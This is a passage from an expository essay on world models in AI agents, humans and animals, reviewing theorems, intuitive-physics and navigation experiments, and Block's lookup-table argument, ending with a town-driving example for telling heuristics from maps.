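A heuristic such as "phone first" can therefore be enough for a one-step goal. In this theorem, an agent needs more precise knowledge only when goals have several steps. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the same reason for the flaw in the good regulator theorem. A policy that always does the same thing can be enough for immediate control, but it fails when a task needs several coordinated steps.

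### Agents that fail at some goals

The theorem's guarantee disappears if an agent always fails at even one achievable goal, because its failure rate for the whole set of goals is then 1. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, and all of them failed completely at some goals.

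This test used simpler queries, which compared a run of successes with a run of failures. If a perfect agent prefers "ready on three checks in a row" to "not ready on a single check", but prefers "not ready on a single check" to "ready on four checks in a row", the probability that the suit is ready must be between about 0.68 and 0.72. At a depth of 50, the estimates were off by an average of 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Deeper queries barely improved the estimates for the least experienced agents, presumably because the error was in what those agents had learned.

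So the method can work when the theorem offers no guarantee. The method used only the agents' choices, but these agents planned with explicit models that they had built from experience. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model known to exist. It gives no evidence that an agent built in some other way would develop one.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that the requirement becomes impossible to meet as goals get deeper. They consider imperfect agents whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state. For any failure rate below 1, there is some goal at which such an agent does worse than that rate allows. For example, if errors compound and an agent does each step 99% as well as possible, it is about 37% as successful as the best agent after 100 steps, and less than 1% as successful after 500. For a probability of 0.5, the theorem's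 bound on the model's error would then never fall below about 0.12, however deep the goals. This weakens the claim that even a poor agent must have a very accurate model if its goals are deep enough, though it doesn't refute the theorem.

Lu and colleagues expect real agents to have accurate models of only parts of their environment. In a maze with 625 states, they checked which of an agent's transition probabilities were accurate. When they put a key and a door where the probabilities were accurate, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper where the probabilities were inaccurate, the agent behaved erratically and often moved in loops. The check requires the true probabilities or good estimates of them, so it is better suited to simulators than to real settings such as courtrooms.

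Nayebi relaxes the requirement in another way, by averaging the failure rate over a set of test goals, so an agent can fail completely at a few of them. However, part of the possible error then depends on that average and does not shrink as the goals get deeper.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. An agent that tossed a coin to decide which door to use would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing, so this version requires a failure rate below 0.5. The guarantee is also weaker. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error could be as large as about 0.12, instead of 0.07.

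Cifuentes also dropped the assumption that the agent can observe which state it is in. The theorem still holds if all states look the same, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. The agent only needs to know at the start which outcome is more likely. Once it has committed itself, it can move at random until it has made the required number of attempts, without detecting that it has made them.

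Cifuentes calls the result "somewhat counterintuitive" and accepts that it might not hold if agents were penalized for slowness. An agent whose goals concern only what it can observe might also not need to know anything about the hidden world. The extension's proof is therefore valid, but it concerns an odd kind of success and has little bearing on how an agent finds its way with limited information.

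Nayebi's tests are about observations, which makes them closer to ordinary life. Different hidden processes can produce the same observations, so success at these tests doesn't always reveal the true transition probabilities. But the agent does need memory to succeed. Suppose the woman sees an empty wardrobe on two mornings, and on one of them her sister has just texted to say she has the suit. If success depends on predicting what the shop assistant will say, the woman's memory has to differ between the two mornings. Such a memory resembles the record that Marcus thinks language models lack, but it only has to keep the differences that the tests depend on.

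Nayebi also identifies knowledge that no amount of success at such goals guarantees. If the woman knows the exact transition probabilities, she knows how often phoning and going in person each work, but she can't tell from them whether going in person would have succeeded on a morning when phoning failed.

### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues say they proved that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A lookup table with the best action for every history and goal would have a failure rate of 0, so the theorem would apply to it. Nobody could build a complete table, because the number of possible goals grows very fast with depth. But the proof uses only a small set of either-or goals for each transition, and a modest table could cover those. We could work out the 0.7 from where the table's entries switch from one door to the other, but the table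 would never use that number to work out anything else.

The theorem supports the view that world models come in degrees. The accuracy it guarantees for an agent's world model rises as the agent succeeds more often and at deeper goals, and there is no point at which a set of heuristics becomes a world model. Heuristics that achieved enough of these goals, however untidy, would together have to contain accurate transition probabilities. This fits Alexander's idea that messy patterns of thought approximate an ideal when they perform well.

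Marcus can use the same theorem, because it implies that a system without accurate information about what leads to what can't succeed across a wide range of long tasks. This is close to his reason for wanting explicit models. But the theorem gives him no reason to prefer records that a programmer can read, because the information can take any form.

It also limits what we can conclude from Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model. A robot may work without a separate map, but if it achieves enough deep goals by reacting, its reactions contain the information a map would.

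None of this shows that training will produce such an agent. *Convergence Towards World-Models*, an online essay, gives an informal reason to expect that it might. The more steps between an action and its reward, the more facts about the environment affect which action is best. Training for distant rewards should therefore favour systems that keep track of those facts. In the essay's account, these systems still use heuristics, but the heuristics take their inputs from the world model, as a chess grandmaster's rules of thumb respond to the moves that both players may make next. If that is right, finding heuristics in a person or a network is not evidence that a world model is absent.

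Failure is weak evidence too that an agent lacks a world model, because the theorem works in only one direction. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may know how its world works and still fail because it plans badly. Lu and colleagues make no claim about the parts of the maze where the agent's model failed their check, because they can't tell whether poor planning or an inaccurate model caused the failure.

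### How far a language model fits the assumptions

Language models come closest to meeting the assumption about goals, since a user can state a goal in the prompt and the output depends on it. Their choice of words is also partly random, which Cifuentes's version allows. Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains how training on text could teach both a policy and a transition model. For example, a story might say that a woman hands over her ticket and receives her suit. A network that learns to predict this story may learn what to do to get a suit, what happens after someone hands over a ticket, and what a person who has just received a suit probably did. Zhu suggests that such training can achieve this but does not prove that it does.

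The assumptions about the environment fit less well. The theorem requires a finite number of possible states. Texts up to a given length meet this requirement, but nobody has a list of the possible states of a kitchen or a courtroom. The agent must also always be able to return to any earlier state, but a suit cut into rags cannot be restored. The probabilities must stay the same, but shops change their opening hours. Finally, the theorem concerns a single environment, whereas Zhu describes general-purpose agents as working in many environments and having to infer from experience which one they are in.

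The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state at every step, like a chess player who can look at the board before each move. The agent therefore doesn't need to keep track of the state, an ability that matters a great deal to Marcus. It could meet the theorem's conditions without being able to reconstruct the board from the moves, so Nayebi's result about memory is more relevant to Marcus's complaint.

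Someone would also have to show that a language model meets the requirement for success. Richens et al. and Lu et al. tested small planning programs in artificial worlds, where they could calculate the best possible result for every goal. For most requests to a chatbot, nobody knows what the best possible agent would achieve, so nobody can calculate the failure rate.

Another difficulty is that the either-or queries record only the agent's first choice. Giving a chatbot one of these queries is much like asking it which of two things is more likely, and it may answer correctly but not act on that answer, as ChatGPT's illegal queen move showed.

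## What human and animal errors show about the models in our heads

We can often learn more about how someone reached an answer when the answer is wrong. Someone who imagines a scene correctly but roughly will go wrong mainly when the outcome is close. If she leaves something out, she will go wrong when that thing matters. If she follows a rule of thumb, she will go wrong wherever the rule fails, even when picturing the scene would make the answer obvious.

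Psychologists have looked for these patterns in how people predict falling objects, explain machines, find their way and plan. In many of these experiments, people watch a ball or walk through a maze. This avoids the problem with Luria's interviews, in which people had to accept an unfamiliar premise.

### Balls that keep curving

In a study published in 1980, Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green showed students drawings of curved tubes lying flat and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it came out. The ball goes straight, because nothing makes it turn once it leaves the tube. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reported that 33% of the students drew a curved path for a C-shaped tube and 51% did for a spiral one. Some said the tube gave the ball a curving "momentum" that would gradually run out, much as medieval scholars had thought.

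McCloskey concluded that many people have a coherent theory of motion whose laws are false. Such a person would have an inaccurate transition model. They should then predict the same wrong path for any object that comes out of the tube, because they would apply the same false law each time.

Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986), in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, found that people who solve a familiar problem often fail an equivalent, less familiar one. They showed 80 students a clear plastic tube wound into a spiral and asked them to draw the path of water from a hose, and of a steel ball, after leaving the tube. For the water, 53 students correctly drew a straight path, but only 31 did for the ball. Solving the water problem first didn't clearly help. Among students who got the water right, 58% of those who drew the ball second also got the ball right,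 compared with 37% of those who drew it first. These groups had only 26 and 27 students, so the difference could be due to chance, though the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

A second experiment added a rifle with a curved barrel. One student, who had taken two years of physics at school and got As, said that bullets always go straight and that water seems to as well, but imagined the ball "just following around the tube". Kaiser and colleagues proposed that people first search their memories for a similar event, and reason from general principles only if they don't find one. The first step is similar to using a lookup table. People who have used a garden hose have an answer for hoses, but don't necessarily extend it to steel balls.

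Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, doubted that people's wrong answers came from a settled theory. They noted that the evidence for one came largely from interviews with 13 people, 11 of whom McCloskey had credited with it. In their first experiment, 60 people answered four problems about motion, each in three versions. One version of the tube problem added a straight piece at the start, and another turned the tube so that the exit pointed down the page. Some people drew the path and others chose it from four options. None of this should matter to someone who believes in curving momentum, but details of the display and the way of responding affected both the answers and the explanations. Cooke and Breedin concluded that people put their explanations together on the spot, and Marcus says much the same about language models' answers.

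These mistakes also fit badly with Alexander's idea that children use the same processes as adults, only less well. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) gave the tube problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. Preschoolers did as well as the college students, and schoolchildren did worse than both. A process that only improved with age would not produce this drop in performance. The schoolchildren may have learned a rule about curved motion that the younger children did not yet know.

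*The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* reports that people were more accurate when they had to catch a real ball coming out of a tube than when they predicted its path. A person's actions and predictions can therefore reflect different answers to the same question. But people sometimes make the error when they act, too. Cooke and Breedin cite an experiment in which 25% of people tried to send a puck through a curved tube by pushing it along a curve.

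Researchers still disagree about how much these mistakes matter outside the laboratory. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, supporters of mental simulation say the mistakes largely disappear when people see realistic, moving scenes instead of sketches. But the review *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* finds that the mistakes often persist even when people handle real objects.

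### Judging whether a tower will fall

People make a different kind of mistake with the block towers that Tenenbaum cites as evidence of simulation. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013), Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", named after the software that works out how objects move in a video game. Their program assumes that an observer sees only roughly where each block is, so it shifts the blocks by small random amounts, typically a fifth of a block's shorter side. It also allows for a slight push. It then works out how the blocks would move under gravity, repeats the process many times and averages the share of blocks that fall.

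Thirteen people rated how likely 60 towers of ten blocks were to fall, seeing each tower six times. They were right only 66% of the time, but their average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the program's, where 1 would be a perfect match. When Battaglia and colleagues gave the program the blocks' exact positions and took away the push, it became better at physics, but the correlation fell to 0.64.

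One tower was delicately balanced but would have stood. People rated it among the least stable in the set. The program with blurred positions made the same mistake, because almost any small shift brings that tower down. Someone whose simulation and picture of the tower were both roughly correct would tend to make this kind of error.

The main alternative to simulation is that people use rules of thumb. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* gives the example of someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall off a table and may expect a half-supported plate to fall too. Battaglia and colleagues tested combinations of visible features, such as the number, position and height of the blocks. In every experiment, including an extra one in which all the towers were the same height, these features predicted people's ratings less well than the simulation did. Better-chosen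 features might have done better, but they would also have had to predict people's answers to a series of new questions.

In one of these experiments, ten people judged which way a tower would fall. With no change to its settings, the program came within 45 degrees of their average answer for 89% of the towers. In another, some blocks were ten times as heavy as others. The program's correlation with people's judgments was 0.80, but only 0.63 when it ignored weight. In the hardest experiment, another ten people answered the question about red and yellow blocks on a bumped table, and some tables had barriers fixed to their edges. When people didn't know which direction the bump would come from, the correlation was 0.89, and it dropped to 0.68 if the program ignored the barriers. People evidently took weight and barriers into account in roughly the right proportions.

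The groups were small, and averages can hide individuals who used simple rules. The match also doesn't establish how the brain makes these predictions. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that rules could be about as flexible as a simulation if they described how objects behave in many kinds of situations. But a set of rules that predicts how new arrangements of heavy and light blocks will behave when the table is bumped is a transition model by the definition used so far, even if nothing in the head resembles a film.

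Even supporters of simulation think it is rough. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in people's ratings that each judgement used between three and seven runs. They also found signs that people fall back on other heuristics when a simulation would need too much time and precision. *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers* (Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl, 2026) reports a bias towards physical stability in people's short-term memory of such towers, so some errors may arise before any simulation begins.

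### When two events seem likelier than one

Random shifts and a small number of runs can't explain one mistake people make about falling objects. It resembles the mistake in a well-known puzzle by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a woman called Linda, who cares about social justice and opposes nuclear weapons. In their study, 85% of people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The usual explanation for this mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, is that people judge how well the description fits their idea of a feminist and use that as a rule of thumb for probability.

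Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger (2026), in *The conjunction fallacy in perception*, note that most studies of the fallacy use ambiguous stories. For example, someone may hear "Linda is a bank teller" as implying that she isn't a feminist. Ludwin-Peery et al. (2020) looked for the fallacy in short films instead. The idea came from Ernest Davis, who wrote the tests of GPT-3 with Marcus that same year.

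In one experiment, sixty people watched a film in which a pink ball drops towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flies towards the ball. The film stops after 0.7 seconds, before the two can meet. The viewers rated how likely the ball was to end up on the grass. At another point, they saw the same scene and rated how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the ball and the ball would then end up on the grass. On average, they gave the single event 37% and the combination 45%. None of them mentioned unprompted that any scenes had appeared twice.

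A simulation that counts outcomes can't produce this result on average. If the cannonball hits the ball and the ball lands on the grass in 45 of 100 imagined runs, then the ball lands on the grass in at least 45 of them. Someone who imagines only four runs each time might answer inconsistently by chance, but her errors would not consistently favour the combination.

Ludwin-Peery et al. repeated the experiment with 180 people and three wordings, one of which asked "how likely is it that both will happen". The gap remained at about 7 points and hardly differed between wordings. With another 100 people and new scenes, the gap was about 10 points for two balls flying out of tubes, 4 for a ball that might bounce off a board into a tube, and 5 for the stability of a tower containing a block of unknown weight. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* also found some set-ups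 without the gap. The physics error seems to be distinct from the Linda mistake, because in follow-up work people's errors about physics were not related to their errors about Linda or dice, though the latter two were related to each other.

*Limits on the use of simulation in physical reasoning* (2019), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, adds two kinds of mistake that are difficult to reconcile with the idea that people keep a dependable inner record. People routinely lost track of which object was which, and they often got the order of physical events wrong when predicting them. By Marcus's standard, some of the people in these experiments didn't have a world model of the scene in front of them.

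### A simulation with parts left out

Supporters of simulation replied that people can still commit the fallacy if they simulate only part of the scene. Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, suggest that people sometimes leave out objects that the question doesn't mention. For example, when asked "Will the pink ball land on the grass?", some people may picture the ball falling without the cannonball, because the question doesn't mention it.

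Let $H$ stand for the cannonball hitting the ball, $G$ for the ball ending up on the grass, and $s$ for the probability that someone includes the cannonball without a reminder. Her estimate for the grass should then average

$$p(G) = s\,\bigl[p(H)\,p(G\mid H) + (1-p(H))\,p(G\mid \text{no hit})\bigr] + (1-s)\,p(G\mid \text{no hit})$$

The question about both events mentions the cannonball, so everyone includes it and the estimate is $p(H)\,p(G\mid H)$.

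Suppose the pink ball is above the hole and the cannonball has an 80% chance of hitting it. The ball ends up on the grass 90% of the time after a hit and 10% of the time after a miss. The probability that the cannonball hits the ball and the ball ends up on the grass is 72%, and the probability that it ends up on the grass, hit or not, is 74%. But if people leave out the cannonball 13% of the time, their average estimate for the grass falls to 66%, below their answer for both events. Now suppose the ball is above the grass, where it ends up 40% of the time after a hit and 95% of the time after a miss. The probability of both events is 32%, and leaving out the cannonball equally often raises the average estimate for the grass from 51% to 57%. The conjunction fallacy should therefore disappear in scenes like this one.

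Bass and colleagues tested 15 scenes on 60 people, and the fallacy appeared in some scenes and not others, broadly as they had predicted. In the scenes most like those of Ludwin-Peery et al., people rated the two events together 9 points more likely than the grass alone. Across all 15 scenes, they rated the two together about 6 points less likely, as they should. The model fit best when it assumed that people included the cannonball 87% of the time, and the gaps it then predicted correlated at 0.91 with the real ones.

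This is good evidence that people leave things out, but the predictions fit less closely than the correlation suggests. They typically missed the size of the gap by about 13 points, which is more than the 9-point fallacy. For two of the five starting positions, the model predicted little or no fallacy, but people still committed it. Bass and colleagues also calculated the predictions from people's own ratings of the separate events, so the study tested how people combine these judgements, not whether they reach them by simulation. The tower with the block of unknown weight, where no object moves until the tower falls, still needs an explanation.

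As with utility, this account could be made to fit almost any behaviour if researchers chose for each scene which objects people ignored. Bass and colleagues avoided this by using the same 87% for every scene, but they don't yet have a theory of what people treat as relevant. Without one, the account combines a partial world model with an unexplained heuristic for deciding what goes into it.

### Whether fitted models describe minds

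Marcus and Davis had raised a broader version of this worry in 2013, in a *Psychological Science* paper called "How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?" The paper criticized research, including Tenenbaum's, that treats the mind as a nearly ideal calculator of probabilities. They argued that this research looked successful partly because researchers chose tasks that people do well and adjusted each model's details to fit the results. Other equally reasonable tasks or assumptions, they argued, could make people look far from ideal. They also objected to treating "probabilistic" as if it meant "optimal".

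In 2015, Noah Goodman, Tenenbaum, Battaglia, Hamrick and others disputed several of the specific criticisms. They said they used such models to state exact hypotheses about what people know and how they reason, without assuming that people are optimal. Marcus and Davis answered that the field still lacked principles for predicting which model would apply to which task.

The tower experiments partly address the complaint about adjustment, because most of the settings chosen for the first experiment also worked for the later ones. They don't address the complaint about choice of tasks. The same students who can judge what will happen when a table is bumped may draw a ball curving through the air, so a theory of the first task alone would leave out part of how people think about motion.

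Nine years before Marcus told Alexander that GPT-3 lacked cognitive models of the world, he criticized some of the most detailed evidence that people have them, because he thought it overstated how closely people match a formal ideal. The two positions are consistent if people's models are real but don't work like a physics engine. People can know that water will stay in a closed bottle, for example, without simulating how it splashes. But anyone who takes this view needs other evidence that the models exist, and people's good sense isn't enough.

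### How a bicycle works

People also overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips, cylinder locks and flush toilets on a seven-point scale. People then wrote full, step-by-step explanations of some of the devices and rated their understanding again. Ratings fell after the explanations, both in the first study, of 16 Yale graduate students, and in later studies with other groups. People misjudged their knowledge of facts, procedures and film plots much less. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that one reason is that people can see how the parts of a device move when it is in front of them, and mistake what they can work out by looking for what they already know.

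In 2006 Rebecca Lawson tested such knowledge by giving people a partly drawn bicycle and asking them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. She also had them choose the correct arrangement from several drawings. Many ran the chain around both wheels, which would stop the front wheel from turning to steer. Expert cyclists made fewer mistakes but still made some, and so did people who had a real bicycle in view.

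A person who had imagined turning the handlebars might have noticed the problem, so these drawings look more like a list of parts put together by a loose rule, such as "the chain connects the wheels", than like the output of a slightly inaccurate simulation. Yet most people who draw an impossible bicycle can ride a real one. They don't need to store how it works, because the bicycle is there when they use it. This is close to what Brooks meant by calling the world its own best model.

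### Finding the way home

Marcus gave ants as an example of animals with a world model, and desert ants make a revealing mistake when they are moved. A *Cataglyphis* ant wanders over bare ground until it finds food, then walks almost straight back to the nest. If a researcher picks it up at the food and puts it down elsewhere, it still walks in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home, then searches for the nest where there isn't one.

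In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested how desert ants measure distance. They let ants walk ten metres from the nest to some food, then glued stilts to the legs of some and shortened the legs of others. On the way back, the ants on stilts walked about 15 metres before they began to search for the nest, and those with shortened legs walked less than 6. Ants that later walked both ways on their altered legs searched at about the right distance. The ants apparently kept something like a count of their steps.

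In these errors, the record works properly but has a false input. The ant keeps a running estimate of where it is relative to the nest, which is a state representation, but it has no evidence that someone has carried it away. The woman who walks to the dry cleaner's because nobody told her about her sister's visit makes the same kind of mistake. But the ant's estimate contains only a direction and a distance, which is much less than a map, and the ant could keep it without knowing what lies on either side of its route.

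In "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" (1948), the psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats learn maps of their surroundings. In one experiment, his group taught rats a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and offered them 18 new paths that fanned out. The rats most often chose the path that led almost exactly to where the food had been; 36% took it, compared with about 6% expected by chance. A rat that had learned only a series of turns would not know which path to take. But a lamp stood near the food during training and testing, so a rat could also have done well by heading for the light.

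In 2017, William Warren and colleagues tested people's mental maps with an impossible maze. People walked through it wearing virtual-reality headsets, and at two places a "wormhole" moved them seamlessly to another part of the maze and turned their surroundings by 90 degrees. No flat map can show all the maze's routes correctly, but people learned to get around it using the wormholes and didn't notice anything wrong. When they had to walk straight to an object from somewhere new, their directions were strongly biased towards the routes through the wormholes and sometimes put objects in the reverse of their real order.

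Random error in an accurate map would scatter people's directions around the right ones. Warren and colleagues argued instead that people store a network of places and paths, with rough distances and angles for each path, and never check that it all fits together. This network would count as a world model, since people can use it to plan routes they have not walked before. It is correct over small areas but can be contradictory overall. The result is limited because a maze that doesn't fit on any flat map gives people little reason to make one. They may build more consistent maps of their own neighbourhoods.

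### Planning mixed with habit

Planning and habit usually lead to the same actions, so Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) designed a game in which they would lead to different ones. Seventeen people played it about 200 times each. Each time, they first chose one of two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second pair of symbols 70% of the time and to the other symbol's pair 30% of the time. They then chose a symbol from the second pair, which either won money or didn't. The chances of winning changed slowly during the game.

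Suppose the left symbol usually leads to one pair of symbols and the right symbol to another. Someone picks left, lands in the pair that usually follows right, and wins. If they just repeat winning choices, they will pick left again, but if they use a transition model, they will switch to right, because it is the more likely way back to the winning pair. Daw and colleagues found both tendencies. People were generally more likely to repeat a first choice that had ended in a win, but the effect depended on whether they had got there by the likely or the unlikely route. A mixture of planning and habit described their choices better than either alone.

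This is the most direct evidence that one person can use a world model and a heuristic on the same problem, but some of the apparent habit in the original experiment may have been planning with a mistaken model of the game. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare showed that such planning can look partly like habit. When they explained the game more fully through a story, people mostly chose as planners would.

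### A haphazard mind

Marcus had himself argued in *Kluge* (2008) that evolution built our memory, beliefs, choices and language out of kluges, clumsy fixes that work well enough. The book contrasts human memory with a computer's, which stores each item at a known address and can go straight to it. People have to retrieve memories through cues and context, so they mix up similar events and forget things they can recall in another setting.

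This concedes a good deal to Alexander. If human memory has no addresses, people don't keep the kind of entry for Mr Thompson that Marcus says language models lack, and their answers about him should also vary with the context. The students who gave one answer for water and another for a steel ball behaved this way. Marcus can treat an inconsistent answer as a sign that a system lacks what people have only if people answer the same question consistently.

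But *Kluge* doesn't concede that people have world models only in the sense that they have utility functions, as a summary of sensible behaviour. Some quite specific evidence points to actual mechanisms. Changing the length of an ant's legs shifts where it looks for its nest by roughly the amount that would be expected if it counted steps. People's judgements about blocks change with weight and barriers in ways that a few visible features don't explain. If a world model were only a summary of behaviour, there would be no reason for the mistakes to follow the details of an internal record so closely.

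Together, the studies support the view that people use local, partial models alongside remembered cases and rules of thumb. The models cover a tabletop, a stretch of maze or the way home, and they can contradict one another without anyone noticing. The main weakness of this account is that nobody can yet predict whether a person will answer a new question by running a simulation, recalling a similar case or applying a rule of thumb. Small changes in the question can be enough to make the person switch.

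## Which errors would tell a lookup table from a world model

People switch between simulations, remembered cases and rules of thumb, and a correct answer rarely shows which one they used. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no set of answers could settle such a question, because a machine could hold a perfect conversation using only stored replies.

### Block's machine

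Block imagined all the conversations that two people could type in an hour. The number is vast but finite, because English has a finite number of words. A large team of programmers picks out every conversation in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by asking each time what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and prints its second line. After the judge's next sentence, it keeps only the conversations that begin with those three lines, and prints the fourth line of one of them.

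The judge always gets a sensible reply, but Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers had done all the thinking beforehand. He compared it with a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are evidence of the grandmasters' intelligence, not his own.

Block's machine would also pass any question-and-answer test for a world model. If the judge types that her clothes are at the dry cleaner's, then that her sister has collected them, and then asks "Where are they?", the machine has the correct reply stored because a programmer worked it out. Changing the story wouldn't expose the machine, since it has replies stored for the changed version too. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. Whether a system has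 a world model also depends partly on the process behind its behaviour.

In practice, however, the table would be far too large. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs of 20 tokens, roughly one sentence, is

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

Most possible inputs are gibberish, so it is fairer to count only sentences that someone might write. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. A training text of ten trillion words would contain at most 1% of the sensible ones. If an hour's conversation consists of 100 such sentences, there would be $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, compared with only about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

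Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what "intelligent" means. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) calculated how long a conversation such a machine could physically cover. At 200 words a minute and five bits of information a word, the number of possible conversations doubles about 17 times a second. Even with one bit in every Planck volume, an extremely small unit of space, a store could cover only about 27 seconds of conversation, because a larger one couldn't get its answers to the judge in time. At a more realistic terabit per cubic centimetre, a store with a radius of one mile would cover 5.6 seconds.

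So no system that talks sensibly for an hour is a lookup table, and a language model can't literally be "a giant lookup table". Particular answers can still come from lookup, because a network may well have stored replies to the questions people type very often.

The realistic alternative to a world model is a compact set of heuristics. Block's example is a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about 200 lines long, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It could also store a remark containing "my" and bring it up later, but it understood nothing. Even so, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block suggested that a small store of conversations plus tricks like these might do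 as well as most people, who also misread sentences and get bored.

### Nine junctions and a closed street

With a small example town, we can work out exactly where each kind of system goes wrong. The town has nine junctions in three rows of three, connected by twelve one-block streets. A trip can start at any junction and end at any of the other eight, so there are 72 trips.

Suppose four drivers work in this town. The first has a lookup table with routes for 60 of the trips and nothing for the other 12. The second follows the rule of driving east or west first, then north or south. The third has a map. To plan a trip, she marks every junction one block from the start, then every junction two blocks away, and so on until she has marked her destination. The fourth has the same map and plans the same way, but takes a wrong turn on 4% of blocks, and any wrong turn makes the trip fail.

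On an ordinary day, the driver with the table fails on the 12 missing trips, while drivers who follow the rule or use the map carefully never fail. The driver who slips when using the map completes a trip of $n$ blocks with probability $0.96^n$, which is 96% for one block and 85% for four. She completes about 66 of the 72 trips on average, so following the rule works better than using a real map unreliably.

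Then the police close the street between the central junction and the middle junction on the east side, and tell all four drivers. The rule now fails on every trip that starts in the middle row and would have used that street, six going east and six going west. The careful driver crosses the street off her map and can still make all 72 trips. Eight of the 12 affected trips have another route of the same length, and the other four take two extra blocks.

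| | Lookup table | Rule | Map | Map with slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips completed before the closure | 60 | 72 | 72 | about 66 |
| Trips completed after the closure | 48 to 60 | 60 | 72 | about 66 |

The figures for the lookup table after the closure are based on the assumption that its routes came from people who followed the same rule. Under that assumption, the total depends on how many of the blocked trips the table contained.

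The table before the closure and the rule after it both score 60 out of 72, so no one could tell them apart from the totals alone. But the table fails wherever it has no entry, while the rule fails only on routes through one street.

The rule had worked because every street in the grid was open, but it doesn't represent that fact. The driver can improve it by adding "if the way is blocked, drive north or south first". This fixes eight of the 12 trips, but not the four along the middle row, which have no north or south stretch to drive first. Four trips would still fail whichever of the 12 streets the police closed. Similarly, Marosi and Antal's chess network learned to answer checks by a knight but not to block checks by other pieces.

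A driver could keep adding exceptions until her rules worked for every road closure. By then, the rules would contain much of the information in the map, and it would be hard to say which exception made them a world model. But exceptions added after each failure don't help with the next unfamiliar closure, so the best test uses a closure the driver hasn't met. Researchers have run tests like this on a network trained on taxi routes, and related tests on networks trained on orbits.

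### Signs to look for

The town example suggests several ways to tell a system that lacks a world model from one that has a model but uses it unreliably. One is to check whether errors depend on familiarity. The driver with the table may manage a familiar four-block trip but fail on an unfamiliar one-block trip. The driver who slips does better on the shorter trip, whether or not she has made it before. To see this difference, a tester has to compare equally hard trips, because unfamiliar problems are often harder too. For example, Pleiss and colleagues' scattered chess positions had far more checks to answer than the familiar ones.

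*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* gives an example of a failure that difficulty can't explain. If someone trains a simple type of network to copy its input but shows it only odd numbers, it won't reliably copy even ones, although 48 is no harder to copy than 47.

Someone with a real map can also do worse on unfamiliar trips if part of the map is blank. A driver who has never visited the east side will fail there because she doesn't know the streets. A better test is a trip she has never made that uses only streets she knows.

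Answers from a world model should be consistent across equivalent questions. A lookup table can contain the route from the bakery to the station but not the route back, whereas a map gives both. Slips also produce inconsistent answers, so the tester should repeat the question. If the driver who slips gets a one-block trip wrong, she has a 96% chance of getting it right next time, but a table that lacks the route will fail again. The person answering must also understand the questions as equivalent. When Luria asked for a conclusion about white bears, the villager may have thought he was being asked for testimony.

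Often the most useful test is to tell a system that a fact has changed, then ask about something the news didn't mention. A system told that a street is closed can repeat this without having changed anything else. Asking for a route between two places on either side of the closure is more informative. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* describes a similar pattern that the psychologist Jean Piaget saw in young children. Children who were taught that the amount of a substance stays the same learned this only for the substance and containers in the demonstration. Later, they suddenly applied it to everything.

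Errors that increase steadily with the length of the answer suggest a procedure that repeats an unreliable step. This counts against a lookup table, which can store a long answer as reliably as a short one. But it doesn't show that the driver has a map, because a driver who follows the east-west rule without one can also take wrong turns.

Finally, slips should become less common when the person has time to check. If the driver with the map catches half her wrong turns, her success on four-block trips rises from 85% to 92%. More time doesn't fix errors caused by a gap in the table or a closed street. A prompt to check is fair only if it doesn't supply the missing knowledge. "Check your route" is fair, but "remember to go round by the north" gives the driver information she would have got from the map.

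### Slips in long additions

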